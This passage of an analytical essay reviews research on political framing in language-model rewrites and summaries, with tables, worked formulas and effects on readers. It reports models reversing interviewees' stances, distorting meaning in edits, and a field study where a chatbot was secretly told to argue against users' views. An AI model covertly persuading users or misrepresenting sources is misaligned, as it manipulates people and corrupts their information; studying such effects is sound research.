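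None of these newer studies measures how often a current general model, used as a moderator, would wrongly flag a post because of its dialect. That rate can't be estimated from the toxic-bert results, because larger models may use context that toxic-bert misses, or from the reward model results, because those concern preferences between replies.

Removing the author's name wouldn't help here, because the cue is in the text. Paired tests are also harder to build for dialects than for party names, because rewriting a post in another dialect changes many words at once, and a clumsy translation may sound mocking or ruder than the original. Mire and colleagues used both machine-translated and human-written texts, which guards against some of these errors. A platform could run a similar test on its users' posts, with speakers of the dialect checking that both versions mean the same thing and are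 equally polite.

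## Rewriting text and asking for neutral wording

People often ask a model to reword a text, with requests such as "make this more neutral" or "tidy this up". The model relies on tendencies learned in training both to pick out loaded words and to find plainer ones. A rewrite can therefore still carry framing from the training text, even though it doesn't have to leave out facts as a summary does.

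A model asked to neutralise the Ledger's report would probably replace "escape", a dramatic verb for a tax decision. It would be less likely to replace "subsidy", although the Courier also calls the payments "help with their rent". A model can treat a word as neutral because most writers in its training text use it, even if the word favours one side. The best wording would still leave the property owners in the first sentence and the tenants in the last.

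### When no neutral word exists

Opponents of the US federal tax on large estates call it the "death tax", while its supporters usually say "estate tax". "Death tax" suggests that everybody pays it, although the great majority of estates owe nothing. "Estate tax" is the legal name, which is a good reason to prefer it, but it also brings to mind mansions and other people's wealth. Using "inheritance tax" instead would be a mistake, because in the United States that is a separate tax that some states charge heirs. Legal names aren't always neutral, as with the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that dealt largely with energy and healthcare.

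The same problem arises with "illegal immigrant", which stresses a broken law, and "undocumented immigrant", which stresses missing papers. A model has to use one term or another, and a reader who sees only the result won't know that people dispute the term.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a way to evaluate models' answers using a flowchart based on interviews with experts. The flowchart ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality" rather than defining neutrality with a single score. One of the paper's principles is that a model should correct a loaded premise without overcorrecting. For a question about the "death tax", that could mean using the legal name and mentioning who pays, without lecturing the questioner about the term. The paper also treats a response as neutral if it faithfully carries out a request for one perspective, so a one-sided rewrite can be acceptable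 by this standard if the user asked for it.

### Wikipedia's neutrality rules

Wikipedia is a useful test case because its editors have written down what they mean by neutrality and corrected many thousands of sentences to match. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) used pairs of passages from before and after an editor removed biased language. They first asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium to label 300 passages, half of them biased, as biased or neutral. Some prompts included Wikipedia's guidelines, and some included ten examples.

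The best combination of model and prompt classified about 64 percent of the passages correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the guidelines made no significant difference. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 classified 83 percent of the passages as biased, while Mistral Medium tended to classify too many as neutral. The models had the same passages and prompts, so the difference must come from their own standards of neutrality.

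On average, the models flagged 63 percent of the biased passages and 47 percent of the neutral ones. At those rates, in a text with 10 biased sentences out of 100, they would flag about 6 of the biased sentences and 42 of the neutral ones. A tool that rewrote every flagged sentence would mostly change neutral sentences.

In one false alarm, GPT-4 flagged a sentence reporting that an advertisement called Barack Obama a "hypocrite". It labeled the word an opinion stated as fact, although the sentence attributed it to the advertisement. A model that treats attributed judgments as bias will remove the attribution that lets readers discount them.

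Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4 to neutralise 200 passages that editors had identified as biased. They compared the words it removed with the words the editors had removed.

| Instruction | Model's removals that the editor also made | Editor's removals that the model also made |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 37% | 77% |
| Rewrite, changing only what is necessary | 47% | 67% |
| Criticise the passage first, then rewrite | 29% | 89% |
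| Criticise first, changing only what is necessary | 36% | 82% |

GPT-4 changed most of the words the editors objected to, but it also changed a great deal else. It added or removed about 14 words per passage, compared with fewer than 4 for the editors. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed. Telling it to change only what was necessary reduced the extra changes, but it then missed more of the loaded words.

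The first column makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because it treats one editor's decision as the only correct one. In a passage about a wrestler, GPT-4 was marked down for removing the word "gimmick", which the editor had left in. The comparison is also too lenient, because it ignores the words a model adds. One attempt to neutralise a caption about a "noted photographer" described him as "widely recognized for his contributions to photography", which is longer and no more neutral.

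Small additions and substitutions can also change a claim. An editor corrected a sentence about a language in Java by deleting "unfortunately". One of GPT-4's versions also weakened the explanation that followed, from "especially because" to "possibly because". In another sentence, a clinic offering herbal medicine "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is stronger, and GPT-4 changed it to "claims to treat", which suggests doubt. GPT-4's version is arguably better, but it adds a different framing.

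In blind comparisons, 147 people in the United States chose GPT-4's rewrite over the editor's as more neutral about 70 percent of the time. Better prose may explain part of this preference, since GPT-4 also fixed grammar and style. It can't explain all of it, because the versions GPT-4 wrote after a criticism step had a much smaller advantage in fluency than its other versions (57 percent against 65) but almost the same advantage in neutrality. The participants were ordinary readers, and experienced Wikipedia editors might have judged the extra changes more harshly.

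GPT-4's rewrites look far more successful than those in Liu's experiment, where models undid little of the framing, but the two tests measured different things. Ashkinaze and colleagues looked for biased words in short passages, while Liu's edits to whole articles went beyond wording. A model can delete "unfortunately" from an article but leave its order unchanged, with the tenants last.

### Newer models

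Recent models disagree about what neutral text looks like. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 rate encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does. DeepSeek rated 87 percent of the articles neutral and Claude 25 percent. The models seldom gave opposite verdicts, so they differed mainly in strictness.

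When the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on a sample, 86 percent of the ratings did not change. They take this as a sign that the definition hadn't favoured Wikipedia. It may also mean that the models were applying a concept of neutrality learned in training, as in the earlier test. But the models had probably learned Wikipedia's policy in training too, so leaving it out of the prompt may not have removed its influence.

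Half of the articles came from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in 2025 as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. Grok writes all of it, and earlier research described it as a "synthetic derivative" of Wikipedia, so it is in effect a very large attempt at a neutral rewrite. All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. Together they rated its articles biased 39 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia's were slightly more favourable to those from socially liberal parties. No humans checked the models' ratings, so the comparison between the encyclopedias is more reliable than either percentage.

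Even when asked only for light edits, a language model can change what a writer meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. One student had concluded that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so it no longer supported the conclusion.

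The models' revisions changed the essays more than the students' revisions did, and all three models moved the essays in a similar direction. The models also saw an expert's feedback on each essay, which could explain some of the changes in content. The measure of change, which compares numerical representations of the texts, may reflect style as well as meaning, but the example doesn't depend on it.

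In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were nearly 70 percent more likely to take no side. The participants chose how much to use it, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more.

*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) distinguishes shifts in framing that a reader could in principle learn to undo from information that is lost. If a model always changed "cruel" to "harsh" and "harsh" to "difficult", a reader who knew this pattern could work out the original word. If the model changes both to "difficult", the reader can't tell which one the writer chose.

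### Articles written from mixed opinions

A model has more freedom when it turns a set of opinions into an article than when it rewrites a text. Yoo and Shin (2025) tested seven models on this task in *Fair or Framed?*, using 31 political topics. For each article, a model received ten short statements from invented interviewees, of which one to nine were left-leaning and the rest right-leaning. The models wrote 10,850 articles, and GPT-4o classified each as left, right or neutral.

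The researchers had already asked the models to choose between left- and right-leaning statements. The last column below shows how much more often each model sided with the left when the left was in the minority than with the right when the right was in the minority.

| Model | Chose the left statement | Left articles | Right articles | Minority gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 95% | 62% | 35% | 25 |
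| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 51% | 37% | 16 |
| Mistral Small | 49% | 51% | 45% | 7 |
| Mixtral | 73% | 48% | 41% | 6 (borderline) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97% | 49% | 46% | 4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 49% | 46% | 3 (could be chance) |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 49% | 47% | −1 (could be chance) |

GPT-4o chose the left-leaning statement almost every time, yet the articles it wrote were nearly balanced. So a model's answers to political questions can be a poor predictor of the slant in what it writes from supplied material.

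Yoo and Shin conclude that some models favor their preferred view when it is in the minority and follow the majority when it already matches that view. The figures also fit a simpler explanation. A model whose output is always slightly further left than the balance of its input would produce the same gap without treating minority views differently. Three of the seven models show no clear gap.

When the opinions were evenly split, only 6.5 to 24 percent of the articles counted as neutral. These low shares are much less surprising given that the prompt described the model as a reporter who "does not strive for neutral coverage", and that an article counted as neutral only if its score was exactly zero. An article with an even-handed headline and conclusion counted as "left" if it had five quotes from the left and four from the right.

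More worryingly, in 33 to 38 percent of cases, a model's quotes had an interviewee support the opposite side from the one in their statement. Two-thirds of the DeepSeek model's reversals turned a right-leaning speaker into a left-leaning one, while GPT-4o's went in both directions about equally. The prompt required exact quotes to be verbatim and paraphrases to be marked, but it also allowed the model to "rewrite statements to fit your stance", so a newsroom that gave clearer instructions would probably see fewer reversals. Readers can't spot a reversal without the original interview, and the speaker's name makes the false statement more convincing.

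Post-training may contribute to the lean of such articles. In *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024) had nine models write 56,700 articles from descriptions of real ones. The models trained to follow instructions showed a consistent political bias and differed markedly from base models.

### When each rewrite becomes the next input

A press release may pass through one model at a news agency, another at a website and a third on a reader's phone. Each model receives only the previous version, so small changes can build up.

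In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran chains of 50 steps with six models. They started with 20 human-written texts, including scientific abstracts, and told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. At each step they measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing. Positivity changed little when the models rephrased, and more with the looser instructions. The texts got longer with some models and shorter with others.

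To find out where each property was heading, the researchers fitted a straight line between its value in the original text and its value at the end of the chain:

final value = a + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process converges to the fixed point a / (1 − s) from any starting value. For example, with a = 0.12 and s = 0.4, a text that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.44 after one chain of 50 steps and 0.30 after a second, and eventually approaches 0.20. The researchers call 1 − s the strength of the pull. The pull was strongest for toxicity and weakest when the task was to rephrase.

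Every combination of model, task and property had such a fixed point, but these points are projections from a fitted line, and the chains hadn't necessarily reached them. The models' ranking also changed with the number of steps. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step but more toxic after nine, so a test of single outputs would have favoured the model that later became the more toxic of the two.

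The wording itself may never settle on one version. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased sentences 15 times in a row and tended to alternate between two similar versions. Switching between prompts or between four different models didn't break the pattern. The researchers kept the most probable of ten candidates at each step, which favours a model's most typical phrasing. Still, the result is compatible with those from the longer chains, because a text's tone can stay stable while its wording alternates.

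Their example began with a sentence about the filibuster, a US Senate rule that lets a minority of senators block most laws. The original described the filibuster as a balance that stops 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". In the seventh paraphrase it was a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating the minority", and the ninth was almost the same. "Steamrolling" was gone, but "safeguard" is warmer than "balance", and "minority" sounds more vulnerable than "opposition". The final version looks blander than the original but may be more favourable to the filibuster.

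None of these measurements covers framing directly. Positivity comes closest, but it doesn't capture who is speaking. Factual accuracy does decline when models repeatedly rewrite or translate text. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and could answer fewer and fewer factual questions about them. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which studied repeated translation, found that a lower temperature and stricter prompts reduced the distortion.

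Attributions are probably more fragile than tone. If each rewrite has a 90 percent chance of keeping "Ruiz said", only about 35 percent of texts will still have it after ten rewrites. A later model can reverse a change in tone, but it can't restore a speaker's name that is missing from its input. Future chain experiments should therefore track attributions. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) partly does this by following complete claims through successive generated articles, including disputed quotations that an article repeats with attribution.

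### Alternatives to a single neutral version

A rewriting tool can list its changes so that a person can reject them. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows each phrase it flags as biased, the reason and a suggested replacement. On 350 samples of news text, its two models found 71 and 85 percent of the words that experts had marked as biased. GPT-4o mini scored the rewrites as removing around 60 percent of the bias. Radwan and colleagues recommend the tool as an assistant for human reviewers rather than a final authority, which seems right given those figures.

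A list of the model's edits is most useful when the writer checks it, because the writer knows what the text was supposed to mean. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a suggested edit that turned advice about healthy habits into an objection to "being forced to do so by law". A writer would reject that at once. Software that compares the two versions word by word is a safer source for the list than the model, which could leave out some of its edits. Neither kind of list shows loaded words that the model failed to change, or slant created by the order of the facts.

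Keeping attributions is as good a default for rewrites as for summaries, but the "hypocrite" example suggests that asking only for neutral wording won't preserve them. The instruction should include a requirement to keep quoted and attributed judgments. An editor can then check that every speaker in the original is still there with the same opinion. Checking only the names isn't enough, as Yoo and Shin's reversed quotes show.

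Showing two framings side by side makes most sense for disputes such as "estate tax" and "death tax", where choosing one term hides the disagreement. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system that turns social media discussions into news articles, produces a separate summary for each viewpoint as well as a merged one. But if one model writes both sides, the reader may get a caricature of each. For the Eastmere vote, quoting the opening sentences of the Ledger and the Courier would be better.

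These methods need tests with people as well as scores from other models. *Pitfalls of Conversational LLMs on News Debiasing* (2024) had news editors evaluate models' attempts to debias articles without knowing who had published them. A similar test could give editors a neutral rewrite, a marked-up list of changes or a pair of framings, and record how many distortions they catch and how long they take.

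## Whether framed summaries change what readers think and do

A reader might learn about a vote only from the summary "Eastmere property owners escape a tax rise." Comparing the summary with other accounts can show that it is framed, but not whether the reader notices the framing or becomes more likely to support the vote because of it. Readers can notice a slant and ignore it, or change their minds without noticing it. To test whether framing changes minds, researchers have to give different versions to randomly chosen groups and compare what the groups then think or choose, which most research on models' summaries does not do.

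### How often a summary changes the sentiment

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* measured both the summaries and their effect on people. Models summarised 1,000 broadcast news interviews and 1,000 Amazon product reviews, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary positive, neutral or negative. Averaged across the models, the summary's label differed from the source's in 26.42 percent of cases.

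An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), reported 21.86 percent. The whole increase comes from two newer models that the researchers added, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. These models' summaries of interviews changed label in 46 and 42 percent of cases, compared with 22 to 26 percent for the four older models.

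Some of these changes must be labelling errors. In a check on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's ratings matched the customers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If it made errors at that rate, independently, on reviews and their summaries, the labels would differ in about 15 percent of pairs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08) even if no summary had changed the sentiment. Three of the older models had change rates between 14.5 and 16 percent on reviews. Errors on a review and its summary probably coincide fairly often, so the actual rate of false changes should be lower than 15 percent. Labelling errors are a less likely explanation for the higher rates on interviews, although the researchers checked the labels only on reviews.

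A summary isn't always at fault when its sentiment label differs from that of its source. One customer praised a tablet's apps and appearance, complained about its storage and battery, and sent it back. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned the apps, the complaints and the return. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but many readers would call the summary fair.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* also tested whether summaries stressed early passages. The researchers split each source into thirds and flagged a summary if its similarity score was more than 0.05 higher for the first third than for the middle third. On average, they flagged 10.12 percent of summaries, up from 5.94 percent before they added the two newer models. In the published reviews, one reviewer reasonably objected that the threshold was arbitrary, and another that the study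 had no human summaries for comparison. The researchers had assumed that all parts of an interview matter equally, and the handling editor replied that summarising would then have no point.

### The purchasing experiment

To test the effect on readers, the researchers picked neutral or negative reviews that a model had turned into positive summaries. Seventy participants read either original reviews or these summaries, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and 52 percent after reading an original. They were also willing to pay 4.5 percent more after reading a summary. The difference in buying is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62 percent, though the paper's abstract describes it as "32% more likely".

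The gap is large but applies to a rare kind of summary. For the four older models, Alessa and colleagues report that only about 4 percent of review summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those summaries raised purchases by 32 points and the rest had no effect, the average increase would be about 1.3 points. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which might reduce purchases, but the experiment didn't test that.

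The experiment also didn't include a group who read faithful summaries, so part of the effect may come from replacing a long, rambling review with a short one. The chi-squared value of 78 is higher than 70 people making one decision each could produce, so the test must have wrongly treated several decisions by the same person as independent. The difference is so large that it is probably real anyway. But the shopping was hypothetical, and the experiment tested only changes in valence, not other kinds of framing.

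### Eighteen ways to prevent the change

The researchers tried 18 prevention methods, some of them for the separate problem of wrong answers about recent news. The table shows five that they applied to Llama 3 8B's summaries of reviews.

| Method | Sentiment changed | Opening stressed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Summarise each third separately, then combine | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice during writing | 13.8% | 15.5% |
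| Shuffle the source's sentences | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Tell the model not to omit anything or alter the sentiment | 15.2% | 22.9% |

The best method for sentiment lowered the rate by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 reviews. It may also backfire, because a model that avoids negative words may write more of the overly positive summaries that raised purchases in the experiment. All five methods made the summaries more similar to their sources overall, but also made them emphasize the sources' openings more. According to UC San Diego, some methods helped particular models in particular situations, but none helped in every case.

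### Whether readers notice

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested what readers notice in news rewritten by a model. They used one article, about local emergency managers who doubted they could rely on federal disaster aid. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrote it in a neutral or extreme tone, with either balanced framing (at least two perspectives) or one-sided framing (opposing views left out). Each of the four versions went to 45 people in the United States, and another 45 read the original.

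On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated how biased the article seemed, how trustworthy it seemed, and how far its arguments favoured one side. They rated their emotions from 1 to 5.

| Version | Biased | Trustworthy | Favours one side | Disgust | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 | 2.62 | 2.84 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 | 2.80 | 3.20 |
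| Extreme, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 | 3.36 | 3.53 |

Readers didn't reliably rate the one-sided versions as more one-sided. Three political scientists who compared the rewrites with the original could see the intended changes, but ordinary readers saw only one version and had no way of knowing what was missing from it. Tone had a clearer effect, more on feelings than on judgments. The version people read accounted for a modest share of the variation in disgust (about 6 percent) and anxiety (about 4 percent). It accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in perceived bias, and no two versions differed significantly on that measure after correction for multiple comparisons.

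The experiment is weak evidence that readers can't detect framing. With groups of 45, it could reveal only medium-sized or larger effects, and some participants seem to have paid little attention. Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers because they were copied, incoherent, off topic or apparently written by AI, but kept those participants' ratings. Careless ratings would hide real differences between the versions.

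The researchers then told participants that a model had altered the article, showed them the original and asked for new ratings. Trust fell by about a quarter of a point, or 0.21 standard deviations. (The paper's abstract says disclosure modestly improved trust, which contradicts its results.) By then participants had seen both versions, so the disclosure may not have caused the drop. They also tended to agree that the model had omitted information and introduced bias, whichever version they had read. Disclosure seems to have made people generally suspicious without helping them tell a slanted rewrite from a balanced one.

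The study didn't measure whether anyone's opinion of federal disaster aid changed.

### One-sided summaries of search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of whether a framed summary changes opinions, in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones, in random order. Most participants also saw a 100-word summary of those results, written by GPT-4o under instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. A control group saw only the results.

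The summaries contained only information already on the page, so the experiment changed emphasis without changing the available facts. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, compared with no summary.

| Outcome | Benefits summary | Harms summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to use the product | +0.09 (could be chance) | −0.21 |
| View of related policy | +0.04 (could be chance) | −0.23 |

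People who typed the same search but got opposite summaries would differ in attitude by an average of 0.77 points on a six-point scale, or about half a standard deviation. Effects on intentions and policy views were weaker, and clear only for the harms summaries. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. The benefits summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic or who trusted AI in general.

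The direction of the slant made no significant difference to how much participants trusted the summary, but they found the harms summaries more useful. Nobody asked them directly whether they noticed the slant, so they may have, but it evidently didn't deter them.

Part of the effect may come from repetition, because people who saw a summary read some of the facts twice. Testing a summary that covered both benefits and harms would have shown how much of the effect repetition caused. The participants also answered immediately after seeing a page whose links they couldn't click. The summaries were deliberately one-sided, which is far from typical. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that 6 percent of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets received left-leaning summaries, and 9 percent of neutral articles from right-leaning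 outlets received right-leaning ones.

### Writing assistants and labels

Models can also influence people who are writing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about a public issue with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had slanted the suggestions towards one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' own attitudes had moved towards that side, and most were unaware of the assistant's bias. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for people convicted of felonies, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about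 half a point on a five-point scale and says it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text.

The final version of the study appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, adds two results relevant to summaries. First, similar suggestions had less influence when people read them as ordinary text. People read summaries this way too, so the half-point shift is probably too high an estimate for summaries. Second, warning people about the bias, before or after they used the assistant, did not reduce its effect. This suggests that notices saying a summary "may be biased" would do little to help. Such notices also don't tell readers what the summary left out, whereas an attribution or a link to a rival account could.

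Labels can change judgments too, at least in simple tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer about 33 percent of the time when the system disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. A moderator who checks a model's labels is in a similar position, although judging whether a post is hateful takes more thought and usually comes with a written policy. This is another reason to have people label texts before they see a model's answer.

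### Covert and open persuasion

The strongest evidence for small effects comes from a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot with web search and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states used it for their own purposes. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The instruction stayed in place for eight weeks. The other participants kept the normal chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

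The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these shifts would be equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it. Velez and colleagues then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40 percent of the covert group still never saw it mentioned. Rarity explains only part of the result, since adjusting for the people who never encountered an argument raises the estimate only to 0.068. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their opinions changed no more.

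The people in the experiment who most clearly recognised an attempt to persuade them also changed their opinions most. The covert group rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were a little less willing to keep using it. After the open conversation, the difference in perceived bias was 1.28 standard deviations.

A framed summary differs from both conditions, so 1 and 21 points are not necessarily the lower and upper limits of its effect.

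| | Covert arguments | Open conversation | Framed summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the subject | The chatbot, if it finds an opening | The researchers | Usually the reader |
| Who receives the message | 60% of the group | Everyone who has the conversation | Everyone who reads the summary |
| What it consists of | A brief argument within another topic | A sustained argument with replies | Selected facts and wording, often with no argument |
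| Which side it favours | The side the user opposes | The side the user opposes | The same side for every reader |

The covert result may understate the effect of a summary, because someone who asks for a summary of the Eastmere vote wants information about it and will see the framing. A summary can also replace the article, so the reader may never see the facts it leaves out. In the chatbot experiment, by contrast, people could still read about basic income elsewhere, and a passing argument didn't remove anything they already knew.

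The open conversation probably overstates how much a framed summary changes readers' opinions. In that conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 212 words, compared with 54 in each covert conversation that raised it, and the chatbot could answer a person's objections. The Ledger's "escape" is one word in a sentence that many people will read once. Some readers will also already agree with a summary's framing and have no opinion to change, whereas the chatbot almost always argued against the user.

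The result from the search experiment, about a quarter of a standard deviation, lies between the two. But that experiment used health topics and deliberately one-sided summaries, so a summary of ordinary political news could well have a smaller effect. A summary's choice of verb probably won't make readers abandon firm views on rent subsidies, but it could have more influence on readers who have never heard of the subsidy and have little else to go on.

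### Competing frames and fading effects

Outside experiments, people often encounter more than one framing of an issue. According to Khatiwada and colleagues' summary of earlier research, balanced or competing presentations tend to weaken the effect of any single frame, while sustained one-sided framing can change which issues seem important and sometimes change attitudes. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested how competing frames affected opinions on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed how much influence frames had but did not eliminate it, and the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it.

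The search experiment also included competing accounts. Every page had four results that contradicted the summary, but the summary still changed readers' attitudes. Competing accounts may offer limited protection if they are further down the page and take more effort to read. An attributed summary puts the competing information in the same few sentences, as in the version that reported both the Ledger's angle and the households' losses. That is some reason to expect a weaker framing effect, but none of these experiments compared attributed summaries with unattributed ones, though the comparison would be simple to add.

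Framing effects also fade. In a 2010 study, Chong and Druckman found that when people received opposing messages days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. Someone who reads a summary of the Ledger's article on Monday and one of the Courier's the following week may therefore end up closer to the Courier's view, even if the two summaries are equally persuasive.

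Velez and colleagues measured how a chatbot's effect on attitudes fades. Before the main experiment, they asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it positively to some of them. The effect on attitudes was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, a loss of about 40 percent. Both estimates have wide margins of error, so the true loss could be much smaller or larger. Timing also affects the comparison between covert and open persuasion, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the time of measurement. If the open effect also shrank by 40 percent, it would be about 0.22 after three weeks, still more than six times the covert effect.

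The purchasing and search experiments measured only immediate responses. People often buy soon after reading a review, so an effect that fades within days could still matter for purchases. To learn whether a framed summary affects a vote several months away, researchers would need to question readers again, preferably after they had read other accounts of the same issue.

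## Why automation at scale changes the political effect

An ordinary framed summary probably changes one reader's opinion only slightly. Newspapers have always had small effects like this, and where readers have many papers to choose from, some of the effects cancel out. For example, the Ledger nudges its readers towards the taxpayers' side of the Eastmere vote, and the Courier nudges its readers towards the tenants' side. If both groups read summaries from one model whose framing favours taxpayers, they are all nudged towards the taxpayers' side.

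Many people now get news from language models, though the available figures are rough and date from 2025. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) estimate that 1.3 to 5 percent of queries to language models are for news. ChatGPT alone handled about 2.5 billion messages a day, so that range would mean 33 to 125 million daily requests for news. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of online news users, 7 percent said they used a chatbot for news each week, as did 15 percent of those under 25. Google's search overviews, the summaries above its links, reach far more people because users don't have to choose them. Google put their audience at more than two billion people a month in mid-2025. Minici and colleagues also cite a Pew Research Center study in which people were significantly less likely to click on a link when the search page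 had a summary.

### When slants cancel out

Give each summary of a story a slant score, which is positive if it favours taxpayers and negative if it favours tenants. Suppose that each summariser's score varies from story to story around an average of zero, with variance v, and that any two summarisers' scores on the same stories have a correlation of r. With n summarisers, the variance of their average score is

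(1/n²) × [n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Inside the square brackets, n × v is the sum of the summarisers' variances, and n(n − 1) × r × v is the sum of the covariances between them. As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. The table shows the result for 1,000 summarisers when v is 1.

| Correlation between summarisers | Standard deviation of the average | Equivalent number of independent summarisers |
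|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.2 |

If the slants of 1,000 summarisers have a pairwise correlation of even 0.1, averaging them cancels no more slant than averaging ten independent summarisers. At a correlation of 0.8, adding another 999,000 summarisers would leave the standard deviation of the average slant at 0.89.

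Correlation between summarisers' slants changes their total effect on public opinion, even though each reader still sees one summary with one slant. Suppose a summary with a slant of 1 moves support for ending the subsidy by one percentage point among its readers. If 1,000 summarisers have equal audiences and independent slants, overall support typically moves by about 0.03 points. If their slants have a correlation of 0.8, it typically moves by 0.89 points, which could decide a close vote.

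The formula does not account for a constant slant. If every summariser favours taxpayers by 0.3 on every story, their average also favours taxpayers by 0.3, no matter how many summarisers there are or how weakly the rest of their slants correlate.

### Newsrooms share slants too

Editors don't slant stories independently either. They use the same news agencies and press releases, read one another's front pages, hire from similar backgrounds and often work for the same owners. If the correlation between newsrooms is 0.5, replacing them with models that correlate at 0.8 raises the standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.89, a much smaller increase than the one from 0.03.

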